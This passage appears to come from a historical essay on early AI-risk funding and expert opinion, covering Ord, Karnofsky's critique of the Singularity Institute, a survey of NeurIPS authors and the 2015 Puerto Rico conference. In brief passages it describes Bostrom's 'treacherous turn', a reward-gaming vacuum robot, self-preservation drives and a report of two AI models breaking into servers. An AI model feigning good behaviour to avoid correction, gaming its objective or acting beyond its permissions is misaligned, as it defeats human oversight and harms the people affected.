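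Ord also guessed at the sizes of these effects. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and equally plausible that work to produce growth or find a better direction would be worth ten times as much if done early. If both guesses were right and used the same baseline, an early hour spent on growth or direction would achieve a hundred times as much as one spent on specific research. He offered no data for either guess.

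He applied the argument to AI using Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the median dates for human-level machines were 25 to 35 years away. He thought this was long enough for nearsightedness to be a large problem. He advised concentrating on growth and direction for the next decade and leaving most specialist technical work until later.

He allowed exceptions for early technical research that could show whether the risk was credible, make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, or help a movement raise money it could not raise with abstract arguments alone. In each case, the research was worth doing mainly for its effect on later work rather than for its technical results.

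On Ord's account, some of the early money went to a more promising use than the rest. According to Farquhar, FHI worked mainly on broad questions of strategy in 2014, which is a form of course setting. MIRI pursued a fairly narrow technical programme that placed little emphasis on deep learning, so it was more exposed to nearsightedness. MIRI's work could still have attracted people or given the subject credibility, which Ord counted as a good reason to do such work. Both groups also did a good deal of outreach, though it was not the main work of either.

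Later funding gives some support to the argument from growth. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from mid-2026, notes that the big funders were all long-standing, apart from the OpenAI Foundation. The rise of AI had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. Tallinn, one of the main donors before 2013, is providing $34.1 million for a single 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he has financed since 2019. That is more than 19 times what the whole field spent in 2014. An early supporter can evidently give far more later than anyone could have spent at the start. But this doesn't show that the early donors who kept giving would have refused if someone had first approached them five years later.

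### The chance that AI would come soon

Cotton-Barratt accepted most of Ord's reasoning but thought it undervalued early technical work. Ord had planned around the median date in the survey, which left time for a larger movement to do the specialist research later. If human-level AI came much earlier, only people already at work could prepare for it.

He compared two possibilities, human-level AI within 20 years and human-level AI 20 to 70 years away, and asked colleagues at FHI for estimates. Their median estimate was that the early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as the late one. But they also thought that extra work on the early case would be 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see a near problem more clearly, and that the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 3.3, so an hour spent preparing for an early arrival was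 worth roughly three times as much as one spent preparing for a late arrival.

The answer changed once he assumed that work attracts more work. Preparing for a late arrival then came out about one and a half times as valuable as preparing for an early one. The estimates also varied widely. One colleague thought a late problem would receive only 1.4 times as much work as an early one, which would reverse the threefold advantage. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, and that people were perhaps doing too little to prepare for an early arrival.

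Together, the two papers support spending early money first on recruiting capable people and donors, working out which problems mattered, and making the subject respectable among AI researchers. They support spending a smaller share on technical research, as insurance against advanced AI arriving early and to draw others in. They give much less support to a large early research programme based on one guess about how advanced AI would work.

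### MacAskill's change of mind

In 2012 and 2013, William MacAskill attended seminars for *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom published in 2014. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that he had found the seminars frustrating and "pie-in-the-sky", and had not expected them to have much impact. "And I've really been proved wrong there," he said. He now thought the work had enormously influenced how people discuss AI, even though most of them don't know where the ideas came from.

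In 2019 and 2020 he had argued against the idea that people were living at the most influential time in history. He summarised his reasoning in 2025, saying that it would be very unlikely for anyone to find themselves at the crucial moment and that technological progress had been steady for a century. By then he had changed his mind. He thought that people who studied the particular trends had made better predictions about Covid, solar power and AI than those who relied on general patterns.

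MacAskill's testimony carries some weight because he is admitting a mistake. But he isn't neutral, since he helped found effective altruism, a movement closely involved in this work, and now studies how to prepare for advanced AI, partly in the hope of repeating the early success. He also described the book's influence on a conversation, without offering evidence that this made AI safer or that the same ideas would not have reached the field by another route.

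His earlier scepticism also raises a problem for the case he now supports. He was sympathetic, well informed and involved in the discussions, and he still thought the work would achieve little. If he couldn't see its value in 2013, a donor outside the group could hardly have been expected to. The best reply is that the work was so cheap that it didn't have to look likely to succeed. A 1% chance of shaping how a major field thought about its greatest danger could have justified spending a few hundred thousand dollars.

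### Hindsight

People now call AI risk the bargain of the 2010s because AI became important, but they overlook the other neglected causes of the time that came to nothing. A donor in 2014 could not know which causes would matter, so a fair estimate has to include the cost of the failures.

To allow for hindsight, suppose the donor could see 100 equally neglected problems, only one of which would turn out to matter. Spreading the money evenly would put one cent of each dollar into that problem. By the generous yearly comparison, that cent would still do about six times as much good as a whole dollar that the donor invested until 2026 and then spent on the right problem. But if the early work was also only a tenth as useful, because nearsightedness led researchers to take the wrong approach to the right problem, waiting would have been better.

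The donor also had some evidence to guide the choice. By 2014 Omohundro and Chalmers had published their arguments, and a survey by Müller and Bostrom had found some concern even among the most-cited AI authors. That is weak evidence, but most neglected causes had nothing like it. A donor in 2008 had less, since neither Chalmers's paper nor the survey existed yet.

Ord and Cotton-Barratt also wrote before most of the money arrived, so their reasoning about timing doesn't rely on hindsight. Someone with hindsight would have given different advice from Ord, who expected to have decades to build a movement. Coefficient Giving now has a team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, and if that timeline is right, Ord left too little room for early technical work.

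### Whether a low price meant low value

A cause can attract little funding because people have overlooked it or because it isn't worth much. In a stock market, a low price is fairly good evidence of low value, since anyone who spots an underpriced share can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up. Nobody could profit that way from reducing long-term AI risk. Most of the people who would benefit had not been born, and a donor who was right would earn nothing for it. Low spending was therefore weaker evidence against the cause than a low share price is against a company.

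Cotton-Barratt pointed out that researchers had a further reason to stay away. If there is a 1% chance that human-level AI will come soon, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it will probably not see it arrive, and by then the chance will seem to have always been close to zero. Few people want to risk spending their careers on work that makes them look foolish, even when the expected benefit is large, so a worthwhile subject could be neglected for a long time.

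These points explain why donors and careerists might have neglected a good cause. They are less convincing about AI researchers who knew the technology and doubted the argument itself. Those doubts may have made the field harder to influence, however much funders spent.

The later rise in spending does not prove that donors were wrong to give so little in 2014. Coefficient Giving attributes its current urgency largely to rapid progress in AI, programs that can write software on their own, and the growing revenues of AI companies. No donor could have observed any of these in 2014. A sensible donor could therefore have declined to fund the early risk groups then and still be giving generously now.

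## The view that the early work failed to persuade experts

Another explanation for the small budgets is that donors gave little because the work achieved little. By 2012 the Singularity Institute was twelve years old, Omohundro and Chalmers had published their arguments, and the field's main textbook described the danger. The AAAI panel had been sceptical overall, as had many of Kruel's interviewees, and the Institute could still name hardly any AI researchers who agreed with it. On this view, T in the formula S × T × D ÷ R may be close to zero, in which case a small R does not make the work good value.

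T could have been low because nobody could have moved the field with these arguments, or because the early risk groups argued and organised badly. Holden Karnofsky suspected both. He had co-founded GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends a few to donors, and people kept asking him to evaluate the Singularity Institute. He wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them, but that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. He gave his full reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which he posted on LessWrong, where the Institute's supporters would see it.

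### Objections to the argument

The Institute wanted to work out in advance, ideally with mathematical proof, how to give a superhuman machine goals that would make it good for people. It called such a machine "Friendly AI". Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had finished a design, believed its safety argument to be airtight, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched the machine on. He argued that complex plans usually fail unless people can try them, see what goes wrong and adjust. He quoted a LessWrong reader, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security, even after decades of practice.

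Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some result, given the data they have, but a tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act. A tool has no goals of its own, so it has no reason to deceive its users, and a very capable one could help people work out how to build a safe agent. Karnofsky noticed that Omohundro had defined AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, and had therefore assumed that AI would be an agent, which was the point in dispute.

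His remaining objection was that the Institute's work would matter only in one very specific future, where AI jumped suddenly from narrow programs to a machine better than people at everything. If progress was gradual, he thought, ordinary AI tools might change the world so much before such a machine existed that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He saw an over 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

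Together, his two estimates imply less than a 1% chance that the theory would both matter and work as intended. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance was enough, given the stakes. Karnofsky rejected that reasoning and noted that the Institute's leading figures did too, because they believed their chances were much better than tiny.

He was less impressed by the doubts that AI researchers usually raised. He agreed that human-level AI might be far off, might be less powerful than the Institute feared, and might prefer bargaining with people to attacking them. But he wrote that if those had been the only objections, he would have found the Institute's scenario likely enough to justify investment.

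### Objections to the organisation

Karnofsky put much weight on the lack of support from experts. He thought the Institute should have won more impressive endorsements if its claims were as important as it believed and it had argued them well. Supporters had mentioned Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement in which either man agreed with the Institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to rely on transparency and strong institutions for safety.

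The early work received at least one endorsement from industry. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn told Karnofsky that Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, had advised AI developers at an Oxford conference to "listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". But a researcher already trying to build general AI was easier to persuade than most of the field.

Karnofsky also questioned the Institute's competence. Its staff published little for their number and spent much of their time on LessWrong and on teaching people to reason better. They seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but had no striking achievements to support this. He suspected that this belief encouraged them to blame their critics' reasoning when an argument failed, instead of improving the argument. The Institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, 22% of that year's budget.

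He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds gifts for charities the donor will choose later. He thought withholding money would probably do more for the Institute's mission than donating, because it would push the Institute to improve.

### The Institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director in November 2011, accepted many of the criticisms. He told Karnofsky that the objections were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. He admitted that it had produced very few peer-reviewed papers before September 2011. Anyone who wanted the basic argument in plain language had to read either an academic chapter by Yudkowsky or a series of his blog posts totaling more than a million words. Muehlhauser expected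 to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all earlier years combined.

Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. Muehlhauser, in the comments on his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), named three texts as official, totalling about 14,000 words. He conceded that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements but said it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought the pages on AI risk in Russell and Norvig's textbook were more valuable than a celebrity's support. He said the staff did so little research because a proper research team would need a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, so the Institute had first tried to build a community that could supply both.

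Yudkowsky argued that a very capable tool would still have to decide what to tell its user, and that this could go wrong without any intention to deceive. He borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that death is certain, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky thought that any attempt to specify a good answer more carefully would raise the same problems as specifying good goals for an agent. He also pointed out that a lot of software acts without asking anyone. A car adjusts its own stability, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because waiting for human approval would be too slow.

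Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this reply. He thought a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would hardly slow down to apply the Institute's theory, so security measures would help more.

Yudkowsky's point about software that acts has held up well. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers themselves, rather than suggesting actions for a person to consider. But his point doesn't answer Karnofsky's worry about relying on an untested theory, and Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky never claimed that Friendly AI would be easy.

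The replies did not change Karnofsky's recommendation. He answered that the more broadly the Institute defined its mission, the more impressive it would have to be to earn a donor's trust. Some readers were also disappointed by the replies. One described Karnofsky's critique as an intriguing short story and Muehlhauser's reply as a dry paper.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Four years later Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and had reversed his view of the risk. On 6 September 2016 he published a summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), and a much longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

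In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject would have a community of qualified experts. Because AI experts did not endorse the Institute, he inferred that they had strong arguments against it and were not bothering to give them. His best guess was that these arguments concerned the difference between tools and agents, partly because friends in technical jobs found the idea of a tool intuitive.

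He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues mostly either had no interest in the Institute's questions or avoided them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. In January 2014 he and his colleagues started a brief investigation. By June he was asking whether the field's inactivity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now", and he guessed that it didn't.

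The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later that year affected him most. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message was very similar to the Institute's, though clearer and more careful. He therefore expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. It received a good deal of praise instead, and he did not find the critics' arguments compelling. Friends in the field told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that there were no strong hidden counterarguments.

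He also learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn rewards, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its conclusions, so a tool might not be able to explain its advice as Google Maps can. He still thought tools had some potential but was less confident that they would be feasible.

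Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The risk combined technical and social questions, did not correspond to any near-term problem, and did not belong to any particular branch of computer science. He did not know of anyone who had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI, as the Institute was by then called.

By his own account, he was wrong about the experts, but he did not think he had been careless. He had understood the basic logic of the views he rejected, discussed them at length with their defenders, and considered whether he was just avoiding people of low status. New observations changed his mind, and he did not recall discovering any obvious fallacy. He accepted that other people had learned more in the same time and had reasonably disagreed with him. He also said he would not necessarily consider someone who still held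 his old view unreasonable, and that his new view might be just as flawed.

His reversal is useful evidence because he had publicly committed to the opposite view and gained nothing obvious by abandoning it. But much of what he knew about AI researchers was second-hand, and his friends in San Francisco were not a random sample. He had also grown closer to the effective altruism movement, although he considered his changing social circle a minor influence.

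One of Karnofsky's reasons is also weaker than he thought. He gave less weight to the distinction between tools and agents partly because he saw no AI researchers using it against *Superintelligence*. But Pat Hayes and William Uther had told Kruel something very similar in the interviews, and Kruel had reviewed a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique. At least two researchers did have the kind of argument Karnofsky had been looking for, even if it doesn't explain why the others were silent.

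He also did not take back everything he had written. He came to believe that the risk was real and that few people were working on it, but in his 2016 account he did not revisit his claims that a supposedly Friendly machine would be extremely dangerous or that the Institute's theory would probably prove irrelevant. A donor could accept his 2016 view of the risk and still agree with his 2012 criticism of the Institute.

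### Three explanations of the failure

If the early risk groups persuaded few experts, their arguments may have been unsound or too imprecise to assess. The arguments may instead have been sound but badly presented by people without standing in the field, outside the journals researchers read. Or researchers may have had reasons not to listen, however good the arguments were.

These explanations predict different things. If the arguments were unsound, careful readers with nothing at stake should keep finding the same flaws, and a better presentation should win few people over. If presentation was the problem, the same argument should be much more persuasive in a clear book by an Oxford professor than on a forum. If researchers had reasons not to listen, they should avoid the subject even when they have no objection to it, be more worried in private than in public, and speak up once respected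 colleagues do. Nobody before 2015 ran the ideal test, which would give randomly chosen researchers different versions of the argument and record their opinions before and afterwards.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Karnofsky thought the Institute's arguments were too vague to refute, because it could answer his objections in several ways and had not said which it would defend. Sympathetic readers found gaps too. Bostrom and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute questioned Chalmers's argument that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution did. They pointed out that even if intelligence evolved only a very few times in the whole universe, any intelligent beings would find that evolution had produced them, so the existence of humans doesn't show that the process is easy to repeat.

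Chalmers answered that if intelligence evolved easily, there would be many more intelligent beings, so the existence of any one of them is some evidence that it evolves easily. Octopuses, which developed intelligence separately from humans, are further evidence. But he partly accepted the objection, so he gave the argument from evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on the prospect of simulating a brain.

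The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because culture and rising intelligence test scores would eventually produce vastly greater intelligence with or without AI. Chalmers replied that a rise of three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. That answers Hanson well on speed, but his complaint still identifies a real weakness in Chalmers's cautious conclusion. It allowed centuries for human-level AI, so a researcher in 2012 had little reason to act on it.

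The argument that the early work was badly presented rests largely on Muehlhauser's admissions. Chalmers also wrote that earlier discussion had often been outside academia and not very rigorous, and he wrote his own paper partly to correct this. The reception of *Superintelligence* comes closest to testing whether presentation mattered, since Karnofsky thought the book's message was much the same as the Institute's. But AI was advancing quickly by 2014, which could have affected the reception too.

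One reason not to listen was the fear of looking unserious, which Karnofsky's friends described among their colleagues. Ridicule was common enough that a blogger who took the subject seriously asked in *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) why it should "warrant derision".

### How much a rejection should count

What an outsider should conclude from the experts' indifference depends on whether they had read the arguments. Suppose someone thinks an argument is as likely to be sound as not, and then learns that an expert rejects it. Assume, purely for illustration, that an expert who reads closely rejects 30% of sound arguments and 90% of unsound ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the argument is sound:

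(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25.

An expert who has not read the argument reacts mainly to how strange its conclusion sounds. If such an expert rejects 90% of sound arguments with equally strange conclusions and 95% of unsound ones, a rejection lowers the probability that the argument is sound only from 50% to about 49%. About twenty of these rejections would be as strong evidence as one from a close reader, and only if the twenty experts had judged independently.

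Usually the outsider doesn't know whether an expert has read the argument and has to guess.

| What the outsider believes about the expert | Chance of rejection if the argument is sound | Chance of rejection if it is unsound | Probability that it is sound, after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly read it closely | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| 80% likely to have read it closely | 42% | 91% | 32% |
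| 10% likely to have read it closely | 84% | 94.5% | 47% |
| Certainly did not read it | 90% | 95% | 49% |

Karnofsky's change of mind resembles a move from the second row to the third. He had assumed the experts were silent because they had considered the argument and rejected it, but then he learned that most of them had probably never looked at it. He could therefore regain confidence in the argument even if no one had improved it.

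An outsider should look at a critic's reasons as well as the verdict, because even a close reader can reject an argument for a bad reason. Selmer Bringsjord, one of the wholehearted sceptics in the 2012 symposium, argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class, so AI could never far surpass people. Chalmers replied that mice and Einstein might both belong to the same class, in which case something else in that class could be much more intelligent than Einstein.

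### Whether the experts had read the arguments

Most AI researchers had probably not encountered the arguments for long-term risk before 2015. The AAAI panel's documents do not mention Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro, and several of the researchers Kruel interviewed said that they or their colleagues had given the subject little thought. Nobody measured at the time how well AI researchers knew the arguments, but a later survey provides some indirect evidence.

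For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academic researchers. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" (the current name for the tendencies that Omohundro had called drives) or had only heard the term. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well.

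The respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Field asked about "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggested that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

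The survey can't establish that familiarity with safety concepts made respondents more concerned. Concern may have led to the familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, who would know the vocabulary and be worried anyway, and Field recruited most of them through a fellowship on AI safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

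Respondents could also know an idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most barely knew the term for it. The response rate was about 10%, so the sample may not represent the field.

Field also ran a small version of the ideal test, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the other was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and none of the warnings had a clearly different effect from the article. This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers only needed to hear the case from the right person. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage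 if they divided evenly, and the reading took less than five minutes, so a whole book might have more effect.

The survey's most useful finding for the years before 2015 is that few respondents knew Omohundro's idea. If most barely recognised its name 17 years after his paper, the share of researchers who had read the argument in 2012 was probably even smaller. People interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to answer, in which case the survey overstates how well the field knows the idea.

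So most researchers' indifference was poor evidence against the early arguments. A few people read the arguments closely and disagreed, and their objections deserve more weight. But McDermott's objections concerned the intelligence explosion, and Karnofsky's were mostly about the Institute's plan for dealing with a superhuman machine. They give more reason to doubt an intelligence explosion or that plan than to doubt that a very capable machine could escape human control.

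### Whether more money would have helped

An audience that won't read an argument is hard to persuade even if the argument is sound. The field could therefore have been hard to influence even if the experts' indifference proved nothing about the danger. But a decade of failure shows only what the early risk groups achieved with the methods they used, and the Singularity Institute had left many cheap methods untried.

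Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disagreed about the reason. Below Karnofsky's critique, Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute could not have made its recent improvements with the funding it received in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that many of them had cost very little. He had written a list of the Institute's research problems in 16 hours and spent 10 to 25 hours on each of several other resources, including a bibliography and an introductory website. Much of the rest came from a beginner's guide to running a charity. When he first telephoned the Institute's advisers as director, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

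If Muehlhauser was right, another $100,000 for the Institute's general budget in 2009 would probably have changed few researchers' minds. Paying a respected academic to set out the argument clearly and answer the obvious objections might have achieved much more. A donor could have seen this by 2011, because Karnofsky raised the lack of endorsements with the Institute's representatives that year.

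## What changed researchers' minds between 2012 and 2015

In January 2015 Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, told a conference that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers". He recalled that the general feeling in 2009 had been that AI needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". Since then, AI had suddenly improved, and some well-known people had argued in public that it could be dangerous. The early risk groups' long and apparently fruitless effort looks more worthwhile if those arguments changed researchers' minds than if the improvement did, because the improvement might have changed them without the groups.

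### The case for technical progress

Selman gave most of the credit to progress in AI, especially in machine perception, which he said had begun to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had written programs that could reason, search and plan, assuming that another part of the machine would supply information about its surroundings, but no such part worked well. Selman said that even the car that won the 2005 desert race for Sebastian Thrun's team drove "blind". Now researchers could connect perception to decades of existing methods, and Selman thought the combination would be a "game changer".

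The advance came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network produces a guess about what is in a picture, and a procedure compares the guess with the right answer and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through about a million labelled pictures, the network can tell a leopard from a sofa by patterns found during training. Previously, programmers had designed most such patterns by hand.

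In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. Their network's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. By 2014 the winner's error rate was below 7%. In December 2013 the London company DeepMind presented a program that learned to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. Trained separately on seven games, it outplayed a human expert at three. Google bought the company the next month.

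The Atari program was modest, but it was more relevant to long-term AI risk than image classification was, because it chose actions to achieve a goal. Pat Hayes and William Uther had told Kruel that hardly anyone was building such machines.

The advance also weakened a common reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. One of Kruel's interviewees had expected the field to need another Newton or Einstein. But Selman pointed out that the core ideas of deep learning dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Researchers had not predicted the advance, and many had moved away from neural networks. If old ideas could suddenly succeed on faster machines, the slow progress of earlier decades was a poor guide to the next one. Selman also noted that Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in the field on an unprecedented scale.

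The order of events supports his account. Omohundro's paper came out in 2008 and Russell and Norvig's textbook repeated its argument at the end of 2009, but most researchers took no notice. By 2014 the technology had changed, while the argument was still much the same.

Still, Selman was giving his impression of his colleagues and offered no count. He also saw large gaps in what machines could do. One of his examples, from Oren Etzioni, was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A reader knows at once that "it" is the table, but a program in 2015 could not reliably work that out. Although more researchers now thought human-level AI was approaching, he found no consensus on what to do about it.

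### The case for argument

The public campaign began in April 2014, when the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in the Huffington Post. According to Pueyo's chronology, they warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute the following month to work on such risks.

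Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in July and became a New York Times bestseller. Most of its main ideas were already in print, but Bostrom set them out at length and dealt with many possible replies. He also explained why testing might fail. A machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, since its makers would otherwise correct it, so they could learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do once it was strong. Bostrom called the moment when it stopped cooperating the "treacherous turn". The argument was an answer to Pei Wang and J. Storrs Hall, who had told Kruel that engineers should build first and rely on experience and ordinary testing.

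Russell endorsed the book, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter. In October, Musk said AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. Bill Gates wrote in January 2015 that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, criticized the book in a review, arguing that Bostrom exaggerated how hard it would be to give a machine acceptable morals. He suggested that programmers could choose some admirable people who were no longer alive and forbid the machine to do anything those people would seriously have objected to. That is a sensible way to describe good behaviour, but Bostrom was at least as worried about how to give a machine the goal of following any such description.

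Praise from physicists and businessmen is also weak evidence of what AI researchers thought. The conference at which Selman spoke is better evidence, because it was aimed at them. It took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015, with no journalists present and a rule against repeating what anyone had said without permission. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) combined long-term risk with employment and law. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky, Vinge and Shane Legg of DeepMind joined its discussion panel. Nobody from the early risk groups had been on the AAAI panel six years earlier, but they now attended the same conference as at least five of its members: Selman, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, Margaret Boden and David Parkes.

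### What people signed

The conference produced an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, reported just over 70 initial signatories as of 11 January in its notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter now has more than 11,000 signatories, including Hinton, Sutskever, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, four of the people most responsible for deep learning.

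At least eight of the 25 panel members listed in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs* signed the letter: the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, and Boden, Dietterich, Etzioni, Alan Mackworth, Mitchell and Parkes. Dietterich, who had said in 2009 that the singularity was perhaps not his biggest worry, was by then president of AAAI.

These signatures are weaker evidence of a change of mind than they look. The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "loss of control". Its signatories praised what AI could do for humanity, including perhaps ending disease and poverty, and called for research on how to gain the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its most demanding sentence was "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which hardly any engineer would dispute. A researcher could sign while believing human-level AI was centuries away. The AAAI panel had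 recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and the letter mentions the panel as a forerunner, so panel members could sign without changing any opinion they held in 2009.

Because the letter's wording was mild, Yudkowsky could sign it alongside Etzioni, who soon became one of the best-known critics of such fears, and Toby Walsh, who argued in 2016 that the singularity might never be near. A letter warning of human extinction would have been much stronger evidence of what its signatories believed, but far fewer people would probably have signed it.

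The more controversial material was in an attached document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They began with employment, law and the reliability of existing software, and turned to superhuman machines only in the second half. They argued that even a "non-negligible" chance of building such machines justified a modest investment in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance, and did not claim that success was likely. In response to those who were sure the chance was negligible, they noted that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

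They also connected the distant problem to familiar ones. If the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner reward it for the amount of dirt it picks up, it can score well by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The error is in the goal, even if the software has no bugs. This is a household example of the problem Wiener described in 1960, and an engineer could study it without having an opinion about the singularity.

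Russell and colleagues then treated Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation, as a topic for technical research. They cited Omohundro, Bostrom and at least eight papers with MIRI authors, nearly all from 2014. Daniel Dewey worked at FHI. János Kramár, who contributed heavily to the first draft, had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute in 2010, according to participant biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). So when researchers asked what they could usefully do, much of the answer came from the early risk groups or people close to them. Tallinn, who had helped fund those groups, also helped pay for the conference.

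Later in January, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 projects. That was about four times what the whole field had spent in 2014. The winners included Dietterich and two other members of the AAAI panel, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. Researchers can also become interested in a subject because funding for it has become available. Pueyo records a less generous view of the gift, that Musk wanted to forestall a public backlash against AI.

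### Researchers who stayed sceptical

Progress alone doesn't explain the change, because some of the people closest to it weren't worried. Andrew Ng, another member of the AAAI panel, had started Google's deep-learning project and by 2015 was chief scientist at Baidu. That March he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He saw no realistic path from better software to a conscious machine with hostile wishes, and he thought that lost jobs deserved attention instead.

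Russell later replied to Ng by comparing the field's work to a plan to move the human race to Mars without asking what people would breathe there. They disagreed partly about timing and partly about what the danger was. Ng was talking about a machine that becomes conscious and malevolent, but Omohundro's argument applies even to machines that are neither.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had also written in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real advances in one aspect of AI with the far harder job of building a machine with feelings and a will. His experience with robots supported this view. He told Markoff (2015), in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, that cheaper robots had more autonomy than expensive ones. The Roomba vacuum cleaner works alone because its task is simple, whereas the more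 expensive PackBot, which defuses bombs, needs a human operator.

Markoff was previewing a contest in which robots had an hour to complete eight tasks that would take a person less than ten minutes, such as opening doors and climbing out of a car. None of the robots was autonomous. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for the Pentagon's research agency, agreed with Selman that perception had made extraordinary progress. But he saw little progress in "cognition", by which he meant the planning that real autonomy would need. The same results that left Pratt unimpressed made Selman feel that something large was coming, because Selman reasoned that the planning methods already existed and had only lacked good perception.

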